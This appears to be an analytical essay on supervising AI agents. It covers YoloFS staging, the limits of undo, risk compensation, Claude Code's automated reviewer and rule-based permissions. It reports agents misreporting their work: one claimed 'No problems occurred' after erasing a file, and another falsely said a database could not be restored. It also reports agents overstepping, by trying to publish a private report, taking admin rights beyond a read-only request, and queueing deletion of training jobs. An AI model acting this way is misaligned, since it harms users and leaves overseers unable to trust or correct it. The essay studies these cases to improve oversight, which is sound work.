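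Feedback can help only people who don't realise that they have stopped checking properly. Some of the users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed deliberately put in less effort when the stakes seemed low, time was short or the task bored them, and one called this a "discipline problem". These users would need evidence that the stakes were higher than they had thought. Others kept prompting the agent and approving its actions but looked only at whether the final result worked, and they might be surprised to learn of a missed error.

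A notice about a mishap can tell users what harm almost happened. After a backup restores a deleted folder, for example, the software could point out that the folder next to it has no backup. Near-miss experiments suggest that people take more precautions when a description includes this kind of information. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) proposes a short summary for users whose agent has stopped partway through a task. It would list what the agent finished, what the system reversed, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. The summary is meant to help users make decisions under time pressure, unlike audit logs, which serve investigators months later.

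Such notices would have to be accurate. If the software labeled every unintended edit a near miss, it would usually be wrong, and users would learn to dismiss the notices as they dismiss browser warnings that are often false alarms. The notices also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

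Giving users a full list of the agent's steps may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work from such a list. Checking was difficult partly because agents make their own assumptions, and partly because users' ideas of a correct result are subjective and change. A list of deleted files is easier to judge, since the user can see what is gone without following the agent's reasoning.

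### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that produces such a list before the changes take effect. When the agent edits, deletes or renames something, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real files as they were, but shows the agent a version of the disk that includes the change. At the end of the session, the user sees everything the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then apply the changes to the real files or discard them, but the agent cannot apply them itself.

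YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned attempt stays in the history, where the user can inspect it.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the agent when it tries to open a protected file and asks the user whether to allow it. Suppose an agent builds a program containing a malicious component that tries to read the key the user uses to log in to other computers. The build command looks ordinary, so the user would see nothing suspicious in a normal permission prompt. With YoloFS, they would see the request to read the key.

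In 11 test tasks, a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code stopped to ask about one of these commands and let the damage happen in the other ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, as when a script copied a program to its destination and then deleted the original source folder. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to accept or reject, so the real files were unharmed in all 11 tasks.

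On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with and without YoloFS (99% and 98%). YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

No people took part in these tests. A program answered the prompts, always allowing the action and turning off repeat prompts where it could. The 11 damaging tasks also used projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code, in which an agent could easily notice a missing file. The results are good evidence that agents can catch obvious damage when the software shows it to them. They don't show whether users would catch the damage that agents accept, which is harder to spot because it looks like part of the task. A user who commits without reading the changes would accept all three that the agents accepted.

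People may read a single final review more carefully than a stream of prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests. However, reviewers on GitHub became more approving of agents' finished work as they gained experience.

Undo also has limits. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested them on files, databases and browsers. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the version from before the agent's edit also erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved later edits in different paragraphs from the agent's, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Aborting in YoloFS avoids this problem because the agent's changes have not reached the real file.

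But restoring files can't recall a sent email. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a catalogue of 536 tools that agents can use and rated how reversible each one is. Of the 203 whose effects might need undoing, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes anything deliberately sent to outsiders. One of the researchers then reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help and judged 67 tools harder to undo than first rated and six easier. The ratings are rough, but they suggest that users who mostly edit files might overestimate how much of what agents do can be undone.

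### Does easy undo make people careless?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the protection. This is called risk compensation. Bhatia and Neuman expect it in systems where an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse. A company might let its agent guess more and ask less, since users dislike interruptions and the system will reverse most of the errors. The company would gain from the smoother product while others bore the harm from the agent's mistakes. A user might likewise skip reading the diff because undoing the change takes one click. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has measured it in agents.

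The idea became well known in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had brought no overall benefit because people in safer cars drove more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, notes that later work proved his results wrong.

Studies conflict on whether bicycle helmets make people take more risks. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had people wear either a helmet or a baseball cap and told them it was only a mount for an eye tracker. The helmet group scored higher on a laboratory measure of risk taking, although the helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the task. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* describes an analysis of real crashes in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated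 benefit of helmets. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not.

Risk compensation can also be real but too weak to matter much. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), masked and unmasked experimenters asked pedestrians in Paris for directions in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality version, people came 12% to 18% closer to a masked character, and those who thought the mask reduced the risk more came closer still. The shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection, even when the researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection and that people come 15 centimetres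 closer because of it.

The same reasoning shows when undo would backfire. Let *R* be a user's average loss from mistakes that undo can repair, *I* the loss from mistakes it cannot repair, and *e* the share of *R* that it saves. If the user becomes so careless that all losses rise by a factor of *k*, undo makes things worse when

*k* × ((1 − *e*)*R* + *I*) > *R* + *I*.

Suppose a user loses $8 a week to mistakes that undo can repair and $2 to mistakes it can't, and undo recovers 90% of the $8. Weekly losses fall from $10 to $2.80, so the user would be worse off only if having undo made them careless enough to multiply the remaining losses by more than about 3.6. If only $2 of the losses can be repaired and $8 can't, losses fall to $8.20, and carelessness that multiplied them by just over 1.2 would leave the user worse off.

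Easy undo is therefore worth its drawbacks for an agent that edits text in one folder, but this is doubtful for an agent that mostly sends messages and makes payments. Users may become less careful with both. This is a concern because Gamble and Walker found that people who felt protected took risks that the equipment did nothing to reduce.

People may be less likely to take extra risks in response to a safety feature they don't notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. A vendor could likewise keep backups without advertising them, but users need to know about them once something has gone wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore his database, and he recovered it only because he tried the rollback anyway.

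Bhatia and Neuman propose keeping undo visible and permanently recording each use. Every time the system reversed an agent's action, the agent's reputation score would fall, which would affect how far other systems trusted it later. A running count could also help the user, who may remember ten easy recoveries without remembering what they had in common.

### Letting a model review each action

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer checks each action instead of the user. According to Anthropic, it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

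The reviewer refused far more planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, but the testers worked in an artificial setting. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file scoring 0 and deleting rows from a live database scoring 7. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

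These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, the number with serious harm would be

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.063 = 6.3 under manual approval, and

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.024 = 7.2 in auto mode.

Auto mode would then do slightly more harm overall, even though it looks much safer in the comparison. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed this much, but the published figures don't rule it out.

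Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Many people who nominally approve actions themselves have standing rules that allow almost any command, so part of the comparison may be between an automated reviewer and no reviewer. That result would still favour auto mode, but it would be weak evidence about people who read their prompts.

Automated review could also help by leaving users with fewer requests, so that they can give each one more attention. An experiment by Yan allows a rough test of this. A model reviewed the 18 actions of a simulated day, allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven that involved overreach. Overreach therefore made up 70% of the requests these participants saw, compared with 39% for participants who decided on every action. Removing harmless requests did not make people noticeably better at refusing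 overreach. They approved 46% of it, compared with 40% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the session was short, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve.

### Mishaps that users never see

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, the agent queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

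After each block, the agent either found a safer route or checked with the user. If it finds another route, the user may see only a correct result. The person who wanted billing access would then not learn that the agent may take far more power than a task requires.

Losing such lessons would matter because users still have to supervise agents themselves at times. Anthropic, for example, still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users would have to rely on their own judgement where mistakes do the most harm, after a long period in which the software had hidden the worst actions the agent proposed. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers already take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. A user who never sees an agent depart from its plan has no reason to give up that assumption.

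Users may not know that an automated reviewer is approving some of an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an automated reviewer approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, automated review was a separate setting, off by default. Users who think they are approving every action, and see nothing go wrong, may wrongly credit their own vigilance.

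A vendor could keep blocking harmful actions and still teach users some of what a mishap would have taught them by listing the blocked actions at the end of a task, with a line explaining what each would have done. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, so there would be enough to report. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, so a useful list would have to separate harmful actions, such as an attempt to publish a private report, from harmless commands that looked suspicious.

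### Why rules written in advance let more through

Users can also set an agent's permissions before it starts, while they are calm and have time to think. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated day of email, travel and personal tasks, in which the agent's overreach included adding travel insurance, reading private messages and deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action, and another had the automated reviewer. The 35 people in the third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule let the agent act freely, required it to ask or banned the action.

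| | Decided on every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). The gap between rule writers and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

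The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they received approval requests for 199 of the 245 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead because a rule allowed them.

Participants had some reason to avoid firmer rules, since "never spend money" would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride they had asked for. But that can't fully explain their choices, because 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for reading private information, where every request was overreach. They didn't know what requests would come, so they may have wanted to decide on each one as it came.

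It is less clear why they then approved so much. People in the first group also had to answer every request, and they approved only 40% of the overreach. The strictest people in the third group could choose "never", so fewer of their refusals appear among the answers to requests. But even counting the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, 148 of that group's 245 overreach actions (60%) went ahead, so the missing refusals can't explain the difference.

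One possible explanation is risk compensation, in which people who have just written safety rules may feel protected and read the requests less carefully. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so the people who wrote rules did not sense that they were blocking less.

Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said they never wanted. Before the task, they had stated their preferences for several specific actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an overreach action but later chose an "ask" rule that covered it. When the agent asked, participants approved the action 24 times.

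Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and after random assignment had ended, Yan recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules. Among only the randomly assigned participants, the gap is larger, at 25 points, but just 16 of them wrote rules. The study is reasonable evidence that broad categories with an "ask" option provide weak protection, but it doesn't show that written rules fail in general.

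The "never" rules did work, blocking 31 overreach actions without needing anyone's attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. After a mishap, a user may do better to forbid something narrow, such as deleting files outside one folder, than to ask for another prompt.

Software could also learn such limits from what users do. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that asks more often about changes like those its user has refused, and less often about changes like those the user has approved. In a simulated test with a cautious user, it paused for all four changes that another model judged to need approval, while Claude Code with written instructions paused for two. But a user who approves everything out of habit would teach the agent to stop asking. Hedwig also tracks how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it recognise habitual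 approval, but the simulated users' habits didn't change during the test.

### Learning from other people's near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

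The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Analysts look for patterns, send out alerts and publish a newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads their reports.

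These features give pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. They don't guarantee that airlines will act, since US airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

The public AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it relies heavily on news coverage, and news outlets are unlikely to cover a deleted folder that was later restored. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but a stray edit falls far below that threshold. Minor agent mishaps are more likely to appear on GitHub, the source of 205 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. But GitHub reports are usually public, which discourages people from reporting mishaps that involved their employer's code, and each software maker handles complaints about its own product.

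Vendors could collect much more data. Anthropic's harm scale starts with fully reversible acts, so the company can grade minor mishaps as well as serious ones. But it applied the scale only to flagged sessions and published percentages only for serious harm. Vendors could also use logs to count the actions that went well, which can't be done with voluntary reports. An independent body could then compare vendors, as NASA's analysts can compare airlines.

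A body that collected reports of agent mishaps might notice within days that agents often delete old files when asked to "clean up". A single user might lose ten folders before seeing the pattern. The main benefit would probably come from vendors fixing the fault, since other people's mishaps seem to do little to change users' habits. Getting reports would be the hard part, because a user who has just restored a folder gains nothing by describing what happened, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a penalty. A scheme for agents would probably have to record restorations automatically, with the user's permission.
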